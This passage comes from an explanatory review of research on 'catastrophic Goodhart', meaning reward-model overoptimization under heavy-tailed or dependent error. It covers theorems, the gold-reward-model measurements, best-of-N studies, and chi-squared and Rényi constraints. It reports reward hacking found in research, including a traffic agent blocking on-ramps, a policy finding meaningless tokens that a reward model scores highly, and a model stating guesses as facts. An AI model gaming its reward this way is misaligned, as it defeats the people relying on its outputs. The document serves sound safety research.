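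The 2024 post ended by promising measurements of real reward models. It also mentioned studying environments where the same action can have different results, and testing catastrophic Goodhart in practice, as possible next steps. The July paper reported the measurements. In response to reviewers' feedback, the authors then ran a version of the practical tests, using a reward error they had built in themselves. The theorem about policies still requires each action to have a single result.

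Several other differences separate the July and November versions, and the paper credits none of them to reviewers:

- Theorem 4, the positive result under a KL penalty, now requires utility to have no upper bound. The theorem needs this condition, because if no output has a utility above 10, the average can't grow without limit.
- The theorem about light-tailed utility and the one about language-model policies swapped numbers. Theorem 2 in the July version is Theorem 3 in the November version, and the reverse, which can confuse anyone comparing citations.
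- The authors added a section on reparameterizing the reward, meaning replacing the scores with some function of them.

NeurIPS also requires authors to complete a checklist about their claims, proofs and experiments. The answers printed with the November version appear to predate the revision. They still list the proof of Theorem 5 as being in a separate supplementary file, although it is now in the appendix, and they describe how to reproduce only the sampling and the search.

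The appendix gives the PPO run's training software, prompt source, KL target and response length limit, but not the formula that turned the number of times "the" appeared into reward. The outcome depends heavily on how steeply that bonus grew. The checklist promises code, but a reader could not repeat the run from the text alone. This is unfortunate because the run is the paper's only demonstration that a language model can be trained into the failure it describes.

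The paper probably appeared at ICML as a workshop paper, since Kwa reported a "decent" reception for it while discussing a workshop on AI safety. The programme of ICML's *Next Generation of AI Safety* workshop does not list the three authors, so a different workshop may have hosted it.

Even after review, the November version omits the independence assumption from the statement of Theorem 4 and gives the KL penalty the wrong sign in one objective. It also concludes that policies with zero KL divergence can earn very high misspecified reward, but only a policy that behaves exactly like the base policy has zero divergence.

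### The dispute over the name

The reader who objected to the word "catastrophic" in 2023 worried that a company such as OpenAI would take the theorem as proof that even the worst case does no harm, and go ahead at full speed. The name would then exaggerate a result that encouraged complacency.

Kwa defended the name by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, which doesn't leave a network much worse than random guessing at the skill it lost. The authors couldn't think of a better name. Kwa also questioned whether the starting point is always harmless. If a superintelligent system can do almost anything, picking an outcome at random might put the world irreversibly into a random state, which would be a global catastrophe.

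The analogy explains the name well enough. The second defence is weaker because it depends on an interpretation of the baseline that isn't in the theorems. The theorems compare average utility with its level before optimization, whatever that is. For a chatbot, it is the level of an ordinary language model.

The 2023 theorem's guarantee that selection does no harm on average depends on independence, an assumption its authors doubted. A company that relaxed because of the theorem would be relying on that assumption.

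### Funding and authorship

Thomas and Kwa did the early work outside any university or company lab. MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, lists both as fellows on its page for the paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso. In a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, which finances work on risks from AI and other threats to humanity. The fund made a retroactive grant for the initial work, then further grants to develop it into a publication with new theory and experiments.

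According to the same comment, Garriga-Alonso helped write the paper and handle the review process. The conference proceedings list Kwa as independent and at FAR Labs, Garriga-Alonso at FAR AI, and Thomas at Anthropic, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes in a footnote that Thomas was not at Anthropic while doing the work.

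## Does the theory explain measured overoptimization?

Researchers at OpenAI had measured overoptimization before Thomas and Kwa published any of their theorems. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first released in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) tracked true utility as they optimized language models increasingly hard against flawed reward models. Utility rose, peaked and then fell. Heavy-tailed error can produce a curve like this, but so can several other things, and Kwa and his co-authors doubt that heavy tails are the cause.

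### Measurements with a gold reward model

Collecting human judgements at every stage of training would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, originally built for OpenAI's InstructGPT, in place of human judges. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with it and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The team used 90,000 of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning with PPO, and compared the proxy's scores with the gold model's.

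They plotted the average gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose own average they set to 0. Two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·ln d)

The numbers a and b differ between methods and depend on the proxy. (The paper calls them α and β, but β already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves and b how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Both changed smoothly with proxy size, except that under reinforcement learning a single value of a fitted every size. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

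Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they added penalties of various strengths, the policies earned more proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but their gold scores didn't measurably improve. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same gold curve, as stopping early would. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

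### What independent error predicts

Suppose first that true utility V and error X are independent and normal, with means of 0 and standard deviations σV and σX. The optimal policy under a KL penalty then raises average proxy reward by √(2·KL·(σV² + σX²)). Utility accounts for a fraction σV²/(σV² + σX²) of this, so

E[V] = σV² · √( 2·KL / (σV² + σX²) ).

Plotted against d, this is a straight line with no downturn. With σV = 2 and σX = 1, average utility reaches 8 at 10 nats. Best-of-N follows almost the same line. Independent normal error can explain the coefficient a in the fitted formulas, but it implies that b is zero.

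Gao and colleagues drew the same conclusion from a theorem of their own. If their proxies had only independent errors that were normal or tightly bounded, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Since the gold score fell, either the errors had some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart's law applied.

The runs with a KL penalty also count against the normal model. In that model, favouring high-scoring outputs always turns a fixed share of the extra proxy reward into utility (80% in the example above). At the same divergence, the penalized policies earned more proxy reward than the unpenalized ones but showed no measurable gain in gold score, so the extra reward seems to have been almost entirely error.

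Independent heavy-tailed error explains measured overoptimization better, because under best-of-N average utility rises and then falls back towards the base policy's level. The table compares this with the normal case and the fitted formula. It again uses σV = 2 and σX = 1. In the last column, a and b are chosen so that the formula has the same peak as the heavy-tailed curve.

| Outputs drawn, N | KL divergence (nats) | Average V, normal error | Average V, error from a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom | Fitted formula with the same peak |
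|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4 | 4.7 | 4 | 4 |
| 65,536 | 10 | 7.7 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 24 million | 16 | 9.8 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 10 billion | 22 | 11.5 | 0.01 | −3.3 |

The heavy-tailed curve drops faster than the formula's curve at first and then flattens out just above zero, while the formula's curve keeps falling. Another error distribution would give a different curve, so this mismatch doesn't rule out heavy tails. But it follows from the 2023 argument about independence that no independent error can take average utility below zero, whatever its tail.

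A gold score below its starting value would therefore be decisive evidence of dependence. Gao and colleagues base their argument on the downturn alone and don't discuss whether any score fell that far. Their formulas imply that the score would eventually do so. The best-of-N formula returns to the starting value of zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning formula does so at about 7.4 times. A best-of-N curve that peaked before 2.5 nats, or about N = 32, would be below zero by the time the KL divergence reached 10 nats. This is only what the formula implies, and it is least certain at the far end of the curve.

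The prediction is stronger for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If error and utility are independent, the optimal policy has the same average utility as it would if the score had no error. That average therefore never falls as β decreases, however heavy the error's tail. This holds as long as an optimal policy exists, which is always the case for a real language model because its rewards have a maximum.

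The fall in the gold score under reinforcement learning is good evidence that error and utility were dependent. Any fall would prove dependence if trained policies were exactly optimal, but they are not. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, whereas an optimal policy would use slightly less.

### The explanation in *Catastrophic Goodhart*

*Catastrophic Goodhart* discusses this problem in section 5.5. The open reward models that Kwa and his co-authors measured looked light-tailed, and by Theorem 4, error that is light-tailed and independent of utility should prevent overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and his co-authors think this happened because error and utility are dependent. A policy optimized for high error may produce features that the proxy rewards but that make the answer worse. For example, if a reward model overrates confident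 answers, a policy could learn to state guesses as facts, which would increase error and reduce utility.

They call for research into why outputs with high error have low utility. They also suggest that it might be possible to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that optimizing the errors would at least do no harm.

A footnote gives two other possibilities. Better search methods might find heavy-tailed rewards in the open models. Or OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed error even though the open ones don't. In that case, according to the footnote, Theorem 1 would straightforwardly explain Gao and colleagues' results.

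However, Theorem 1 matches those results poorly. It concerns policies that earn high reward while staying extremely close to the base policy, whereas the gold scores fell as policies moved further away, usually with no KL penalty. Theorem 5 fits better because it describes selection that moves far from the base distribution, but it requires independence.

The gold-model design could be used to determine whether OpenAI's models had heavy-tailed error. The proxy and the gold model can both score any answer, so the error is the difference between their scores once they are on the same scale. The published analysis covers average scores but not the distribution of that difference.

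The argument for dependence also has a gap for best-of-N, since Theorem 4 covers only the KL penalty. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-N never gets worse with independent error if the error's density is *log-concave*, meaning its logarithm never curves upwards. Normal errors have this property, but some light-tailed errors don't, and with those, average utility can fall over part of the range.

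Suppose utility is standard normal and the reward model's errors, which are unrelated to quality, have a standard deviation of 0.5 on 99% of outputs and 10 on the other 1%. Both kinds of error are normal, so their mixture is light-tailed. Even so, average utility under best-of-N peaks at about 1.7 near N = 50 and drops to 0.25 by N = 10,000, because by then the winner almost always comes from the 1% with large errors. Theorem 6 guarantees that utility eventually recovers as N grows, but it returns to 1.7 only when N has more than 60 digits.

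So overoptimization can occur with light-tailed errors even without any dependence. This is unlikely to have happened with the open models, because a sample of 16,000 scores would have contained about 160 erratic ones, which the plots would have shown. It could still have happened with OpenAI's proxies.

### Overoptimization without heavy tails

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of overoptimization that makes no reference to tails. It studies environments with finitely many states and actions, and describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Any reward function, true or proxy, corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's average reward depends on how far the policy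 lies in that direction.

If the angle between the true and proxy directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first increases the true reward too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can't go any further in that direction. It can still increase the proxy reward by moving along the face, but doing so may reduce the true reward.

In a simple example, an agent divides its day between two tasks. A full day on the first task has a true reward of 1 and a full day on the second has a true reward of 2, but the proxy rewards are 2 and 1. The agent starts idle and raises its proxy reward as steeply as possible, so it adds time to the first task twice as fast as to the second. When the day is full, it spends two thirds of its time on the first task and a third on the second, for a true reward of 1.33 and a proxy reward of 1.67. From then on, it can gain proxy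 reward only by switching time from the second task to the first. It ends with the whole day on the first task, for a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 1.

If the first task were harmful, with a true value of −1, and the second were worth 3, the true reward would rise from 0 to 0.33 and then fall to −1. Under this account, optimization can therefore leave the true reward lower than it started, which cannot happen with independent error.

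To see how common such declines are, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, decision trees and random environments. For each, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. All the rewards came from bounded ranges, the widest from −5 to 1, so heavy tails can't have been responsible. The percentage depends on the mix of environments and proxies, and it doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in language models.

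The same geometry applies to a language model, since its average reward is a weighted sum of its output probabilities. It explains how the true reward can decline, but predicting when the decline starts requires knowing the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and the designer can't write down the true reward.

### Tests on best-of-N in 2026

Several studies from 2026 address the question in settings closer to real reward models, though none fits an error tail to one part of a measured utility curve and then predicts the rest. Zhang and colleagues prove that when reward tails fall roughly as e^(−x^θ), for any positive θ, the highest of N rewards grows no faster than about (ln N)^(1/θ). With θ = 1/2 and N = 1,000, this is about 48, at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. So best-of-N, unlike the policies in Theorem 1, can't reach unlimited reward at almost no divergence. But their theorem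 limits only the reward, so it doesn't rule out the fall in utility that Theorem 5 describes.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, looked at tasks where each answer is simply right or wrong. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers are both normal, with means μr and μw and standard deviations σr and σw. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

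N* = exp( (μr − μw)² / (2·(σw − σr)²) ).

The tails in this model are normal. The downturn occurs only because the spread of the error depends on whether the answer is right, much as in Kwa's counterexample with unevenly distributed noise.

Yano and colleagues used six open reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. The real scores had this pattern in 71% of cases, with right answers having the higher average and wrong answers the larger spread. When applied to the average statistics of a reward model called RAMO on one set of maths problems, the formula gives an N* of about 22. For a Skywork model on the same problems, N* is far larger than any practical number of samples.

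This may be why accuracy usually kept rising even though most cases met the conditions for an eventual decline. With Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, overall accuracy rose from 33% at N = 32 to 39% at N = 8,192. Among the problems where selection backfired, accuracy fell from 16% to 5%, although the way those problems were chosen partly guarantees a decline.

Yano and colleagues also tested which distributions fitted the scores of answers to maths problems by the language model Pythia 12B. For right answers scored by RAMO, a normal distribution passed the test of fit 47% of the time, and a t-distribution, which allows heavier tails, passed 53% of the time. A skewed normal distribution passed 74% of the time, so allowing for skew improved the fit more than allowing for heavier tails. They checked their predicted accuracy curves only against simulated data. On real scores, they tested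 a rule for stopping early, which raised the 5% figure above to 9% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

Gui and colleagues examined both tails and dependence. In simulations with N up to 512, they gave utility a fixed range and varied the error. Independent errors from t-distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom always led to a decline in utility. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the peak moved from N = 12 to N = 32 as the correlation between score and utility rose from 0.5 to 0.95. Better proxies delayed the decline but did not prevent it, similar to the benefit Gao and colleagues saw from larger reward models.

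Normally distributed errors also caused declines when they were largest for the worst outputs. In the most extreme case, best-of-512 did worse than random selection. In another case, the proxy still ordered pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time.

Declines were rare with real reward models. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, or 65 combinations, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt. The highest-scoring answers were worse than average in six combinations, all of which involved writing Python programs. In a separate test on maths problems, with four reward models and up to 256 answers per problem, they found no statistically supported decline when the reward models saw both question and answer. These tests reach only 2.5 and 4.5 nats, so declines beyond those points remain possible.

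One of the six failures involved Starling 7B-alpha, whose rewards had looked approximately normal in the measurements for *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When it chose among 32 programs, its choice was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random pick. Independent error can't cause this, whatever its tail, so Starling's errors on this task must depend on whether the program works. That supports the explanation in section 5.5, but nobody measured the tail of Starling's scores on these programs. Its accuracy also fell from the first extra sample, so it was a bad proxy from the start rather than a good one that got worse with more optimization. Only one of the 65 combinations clearly rose before falling, with Eurus-7B peaking at N = 2 and losing 5.9 percentage points by N = 32.

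The incorrect programs with the highest scores were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, more likely to run without syntax errors, and more likely to come with a written explanation, but less likely to include examples or tests. This is the kind of dependence Kwa and his co-authors had in mind, in which the proxy gives higher scores for features that don't make an answer correct. Gui and colleagues caution that they have shown only an association.

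They also checked whether the reward scores alone could have predicted where limiting N would help. A measure of how spread out the top scores were did no better than chance. It ranked a combination that needed a limit above one that didn't only 36% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 59%. Measures that used the correct answers got the order right at least 97% of the time. They could not test the method by Hsu and colleagues, which uses the shape of the reward's upper tail to decide how cautiously to select, because the public data lacked the rescaled rewards it needs.

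## Constraints that do limit heavy-tailed error, and later use of the result

Even if heavy tails didn't cause the overoptimization measured so far, a developer who expects heavy-tailed error in a future system needs a safeguard other than KL divergence. Several constraints limit this error, but they also limit how much the policy can improve.

### Chi-squared divergence

Theorem 1 works because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the *likelihood ratio*, π(x)/π₀(x), which is how many times likelier the new policy makes an output. Chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself:

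χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) · ( π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 ).

If a policy puts a total probability of c/t on outputs with an error above t, its chi-squared divergence for large t is about (c/t)² / Pr(X > t). When Pr(X > t) = t^−a, this equals c²·t^(a−2), which grows without limit if a is above 2 and shrinks to zero if a is below 2. The table uses the earlier example, with a tail of 1/x³ and a policy that puts a total probability of 1/t^0.8 on values above t.

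| Threshold t | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Likelihood ratio above t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 630 | 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 400,000 | 630 million |
| 1 million | 0.00047 | 250 million | 16 trillion |

A general bound follows in two steps. The change in average error equals the average, under the base policy, of (π/π₀ − 1) times (X − E[X]). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Here those average squares are the chi-squared divergence and the variance of X, so

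gain in average error ≤ √( χ² · Var(X) ).

Proxy reward U is the sum of error X and true utility V, so when a constraint limits how much X can rise, any rise in U beyond that limit must come from V. This holds even if X and V are not independent.

Error with the 1/x³ tail has a variance of 0.75, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 can raise average error by at most 0.087. Suppose utility is standard normal and independent of this error, and a developer maximizes proxy reward with chi-squared divergence limited to 0.1. Average reward then rises by about 0.42, of which 0.24 is utility. Under a KL limit, average reward could rise without bound with no increase in utility.

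When the variance is infinite, the bound no longer limits average error, and catastrophic Goodhart is possible under chi-squared divergence too. For example, if the probability of an error above x is 1/x^1.5, a policy can raise average error by about 30 at a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 by raising the total probability of errors above 100 million to one in 10 million.

### Capping the likelihood ratio

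A stricter rule forbids the new policy from making any output more than k times as likely as it was under the base policy. Average absolute error can then rise at most k-fold, so the rule bounds it whenever the base policy's average is finite. With the 1/x^1.5 tail, the base policy's average error is 3, so setting k = 10 keeps the new policy's average below 30. The worst policy this allows draws only from the tenth of outputs with the largest errors, and its average error is about 14.

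A *quantilizer*, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has such a cap. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the base policy's outputs, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely. This is threshold selection with a threshold the designer fixes in advance. The 2023 theorem that selection fails applies only as the threshold rises without limit, which amounts to removing the cap. Best-of-N also has a cap, since it makes no output more than N times as likely.

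In May 2024, Thomas and Kwa recommended capping the odds ratio for each action, and they expected that utility would stay positive. For a language model, the cap has to apply to whole answers, because if each token could become 10% more likely, a 256-token answer could become about 40 billion times more likely. A cap of k guarantees that any harm measured on a scale starting at zero rises at most k-fold, but it doesn't guarantee improvement when error and utility are dependent.

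Chi-squared divergence and the cap both belong to a family called *Rényi divergences*, which has an adjustable order α:

D_α(π‖π₀) = ln( E[ (π/π₀)^α ] ) / (α − 1),

where the average is over the base policy's outputs. As α approaches 1 this becomes KL divergence. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. The argument for chi-squared divergence extends to other orders above 1 and limits the average error when the average of |X|^(α/(α−1)) is finite. For power laws, this gives the following conditions.

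| Constraint | Order α | Tails 1/x^a for which it limits average error |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1 | None |
| Rényi divergence | 1.5 | a above 3 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 2 | a above 2 |
| Rényi divergence | 4 | a above 4/3 |
| Cap on the likelihood ratio | Infinite | a above 1 |

Zhang and colleagues build on Theorem 1 and prove a related bound for tails that fall roughly as e^(−x^θ). For these tails, a fixed divergence of any order above 1 limits the gain in average reward. The bound does not cover power-law tails. It rules out unlimited reward, but its added constants keep it above zero even when the divergence is zero, so it gives little information about policies very close to the base.

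They also show why higher orders are safer. Under a KL penalty with β = 100, the factor e^(U/β) boosts an output that scores 10,000 e^90 times as much as one that scores 1,000. Under a chi-squared limit, the boost is proportional to how far the score exceeds some threshold, so the first output gets only about ten times the boost of the second.

### Do higher orders help in training?

In the experiments where Zhang and colleagues raised reward scores to a high power, the gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and then levelled off. But they kept β at 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher-order penalties were stronger overall as well as differently shaped. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have stopped training before the collapse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton similarly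 found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a case where they had not created the heavy tail themselves. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to attack an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They passed the policy's response tokens directly to the reward model, without the prompt, which let the policy find meaningless token sequences that scored highly. A separate OpenAssistant model scored the decoded text to provide the gold reward. Under a KL penalty, the attacked model's scores kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. Under penalties of orders 2 and 4, both tended to rise together and then level off, and the upper tail of the attacked model's scores was lighter.

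This is better evidence than the transformed scores, because the errors came from real flaws in a reward model. But β was again 1 for every order, and ordinary RLHF doesn't hide the prompt from the reward model.

### Constraining the states an agent reaches

All these constraints compare the probabilities of complete outputs. For an agent that acts over many steps, comparing only its choices at each step can miss most of the change in its behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) first appeared in March 2024 under another title and proposed constraining the *occupancy measure* instead, which is how often an agent visits each state or takes each action there. Karwowski and colleagues described policies in much the same way.

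Their early example was a car on a cliff road. Suppose the base policy swerves over the edge once in a million steps and the new policy once in a thousand. The average KL divergence per step is only about 0.006 nats, but over 1,000 steps the chance of going over rises from 0.1% to 63%.

A reader of Thomas and Kwa's 2024 post suggested this as a remedy. Kwa replied that the two papers were complementary. Constraining states fixes the problem with comparing actions, but if the constraint still uses KL divergence, it fails under heavy tails in the same way. *Catastrophic Goodhart* repeats this point, which follows directly from Theorem 1 because the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed distribution, including the distribution of rewards over states.

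The version of *Correlated Proxies* published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, uses chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward function whose correlation r with true utility is positive on the states and actions the base policy reaches. In their definition, *reward hacking* occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves true utility below the base policy's level. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its method of correcting a reward prevents such a fall. Catastrophic Goodhart would not count as reward hacking under this definition, because utility stays at the base policy's level.

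Their main theorem bounds the gain in utility from below. With ΔV and ΔU for the gains in average utility and proxy reward, and σV and σU for the standard deviations under the base policy,

ΔV/σV ≥ (1/r) · ( ΔU/σU − √( (1 − r²)·χ² ) ).

The proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to U/σU − r·V/σV, whose variance is 1 − r². If r is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, a policy that raises proxy reward by 0.9 standard deviations must raise utility by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the policy raises proxy reward by less than 0.6 standard deviations, the theorem does not guarantee any gain in utility.

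Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen this bound by calculating the worst true utility consistent with a given correlation. Their bound for the same policy is 0.46. The two bounds reach zero at the same point, so the newer one doesn't show that any more policies beat the base, but it gives a better estimate of how much they improve. In five environments, training against the worst case gave better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Their training maximizes worst-case results directly, so it is more informative that average true reward was also higher and less variable across a wide range of correlations.

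Both theorems require finite variances, and neither gives a developer the value of r. Heavy tails make r hard to estimate even when it exists. For example, errors with a tail of 1/x^2.1 have finite variance, but the variance estimated from a typical sample of 10,000 errors would be less than half the true value.

### What the experiments found

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in simulators of traffic, a pandemic, and insulin treatment, in a small grid world about watering tomatoes, and in RLHF. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the agent's cars blocked the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could flow freely. For RLHF, a larger reward model served as the true utility and a smaller one as the proxy.

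The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy of states and actions | Chi-squared, occupancy of states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
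| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

In the insulin simulator, nearly all the improvement came from constraining occupancy, and the choice of divergence mattered little. Chi-squared divergence had a clear advantage in the grid world. The best pandemic result, −10.24, came from KL divergence applied to states alone.

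The two kinds of constraint are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, so the RLHF row compares only the divergences. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also report that chi-squared penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which helps a developer who can't measure true utility while tuning. None of the environments was built to have heavy-tailed error, so the experiments don't test the case where theory most favours chi-squared divergence.

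### The cost of a stricter constraint

Kwa praised the ICLR theorem for showing that chi-squared divergence works where KL divergence doesn't. But he considered the chi-squared constraint "pretty restrictive" in practice, because the new policy can't become exponentially more likely than the base policy to reach any state. He therefore expected the method to help mainly when the base policy is already intelligent or capable.

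Suppose a base policy solves a problem once in a million tries and a developer wants it to succeed half the time. This requires a moderate KL divergence of about 6.2 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000. With the 1/x³ error, a chi-squared limit that loose would allow average error to rise by as much as 433, so it would offer little protection. If the base policy already succeeds one time in ten, a chi-squared divergence of 1.8 is enough to reach the same success rate, and average error can rise by at most about 1.2.

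A chi-squared limit therefore suits training that makes a model's existing good behaviour more reliable, but is a poor fit for training meant to produce abilities the model almost never shows.

### The same divergence for a different reason

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) also recommends chi-squared divergence, but for a reason unrelated to heavy tails. It assumes that true reward is bounded and addresses the danger that a finite set of human comparisons provides little information about answers the base policy rarely gives.

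They measure this danger by the average likelihood ratio under the new policy, which equals 1 + χ². The Cauchy–Schwarz argument applies again, with the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's outputs in place of the variance. If the typical error on those outputs is 0.1 and the average likelihood ratio is 100, the average error under the new policy can be as large as 1. More data reduces the typical error, but it wouldn't make the tail of a fixed, flawed reward any lighter.

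The resulting algorithm changes one line of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces the usual logarithm with a function derived from a mixture of chi-squared and KL divergence. Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy rather than every possible policy. This result supports replacing or supplementing KL divergence even when rewards are light-tailed.

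### Limiting the reward instead

A developer can also keep the KL penalty and cap the score. In the power-law example, a policy that scored above 10,000 on one in 1,600 answers raised average reward by 9.5 with a KL divergence of only 0.012 nats. If the developer clips scores at 10, the same policy gains only about 0.005, which is less than the penalty of 0.012 at β = 1.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* warns, however, that clipping can introduce its own error when true utility is heavy-tailed. Its example is an agent that trades shares. Financial returns have heavy tails, and an agent with clipped rewards has no reason to consider huge gains or losses. Suppose a trade earns 1 unit 99% of the time and loses 1,000 units otherwise. The true average is a loss of about 9 units, but clipping every result to between −1 and 1 changes it to a gain of 0.98 units.

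Using only an upper limit answers part of this objection. Theorem 1 depends only on the upper tail, so an upper limit is enough to stop it from applying, and losses can still count in full. The agent would then correctly refuse the trade. But it would still undervalue a cheap investment with a small chance of an enormous return, and no choice of limit can fix that without allowing large errors again.

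The objection is weaker when the score was never the real goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* mentions Atari games, where researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. Learned chatbot rewards are an intermediate case. Nobody wants the score for its own sake, but under the Bradley–Terry formula the differences between scores represent strengths of preference, and clipping erases the differences between scores above the limit. Other kinds of Goodhart's law can also still occur with bounded rewards, since a policy can fill its answers with whatever earns the maximum score.

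### Later work on tails and Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reached conclusions close to those of the 2023 posts. It also writes the measure as goal plus error, selects the highest-scoring fraction, and mostly assumes independence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang believed they were the first to connect Goodhart's law mathematically to the tail of the error. Thomas and Kwa's posts had appeared 17 months earlier, though according to a footnote in the 2024 paper, that paper had stalled while one author worked at Google, because it mentioned YouTube.

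They instead test whether measure and goal are still correlated among the selected items, and call the law *weak* when the correlation is near zero and *strong* when it is negative. With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and power-law error, the correlation becomes negative. As selection increases, the average goal rises, then falls back to its starting value, as in Theorem 5. "Strong" means that further selection does harm, but the result need not be worse than no selection.

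From this case they derive the rule of thumb that, with a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, a designer shouldn't select fewer than the top 14%. The rule is far too cautious when the goal also follows a power law. In their own example of this, there is no decline until selection reaches about one in four million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also drop independence in one theorem. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse. Selection then drives the average goal down without limit. This improves on the 2023 exercise about disastrous selection, in which the error's variance grew as outputs got worse. A chi-squared limit would still help, because the bound requires only that the overall variance be finite, as it is here.

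Majka and El-Mhamdi cite the NeurIPS paper for its result on KL divergence and its theorems on selection, then study two kinds of dependence between error and utility. In the first, the two are jointly normal. If utility has the larger variance, average utility keeps rising in proportion to the selection threshold, whatever their correlation. In the second, utility is exponential, error follows a power law, and large errors tend to occur where utility is low. Selection then drives average utility to zero, its lowest possible value.

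They conclude that lighter tails make this decline faster. At a threshold of 100, average utility is about 0.0001 if the error's tail is 1/x², and about 0.00000001 if it is 1/x⁴. But a score of 100 is also much rarer in the second case. In their model, the average utility of the top fraction q of outputs is approximately q for either tail once the threshold is high enough, so the difference disappears when selection is equally strong. The dependence causes the decline, and this agrees with the explanation of overoptimization in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

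Related work has moved away from tails altogether. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, examines how a proxy and a goal diverge when a model learns without accounting for the causes that connect them, such as a hidden factor that influences both.

None of these papers disputes Theorem 1, and some treat it as a limit on their own results. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves that learning with a KL penalty can tolerate a somewhat inaccurate reward model, but assumes light-tailed noise. It acknowledges that KL regularization can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed and leaves that case to future work.

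### Does current training meet the conditions?

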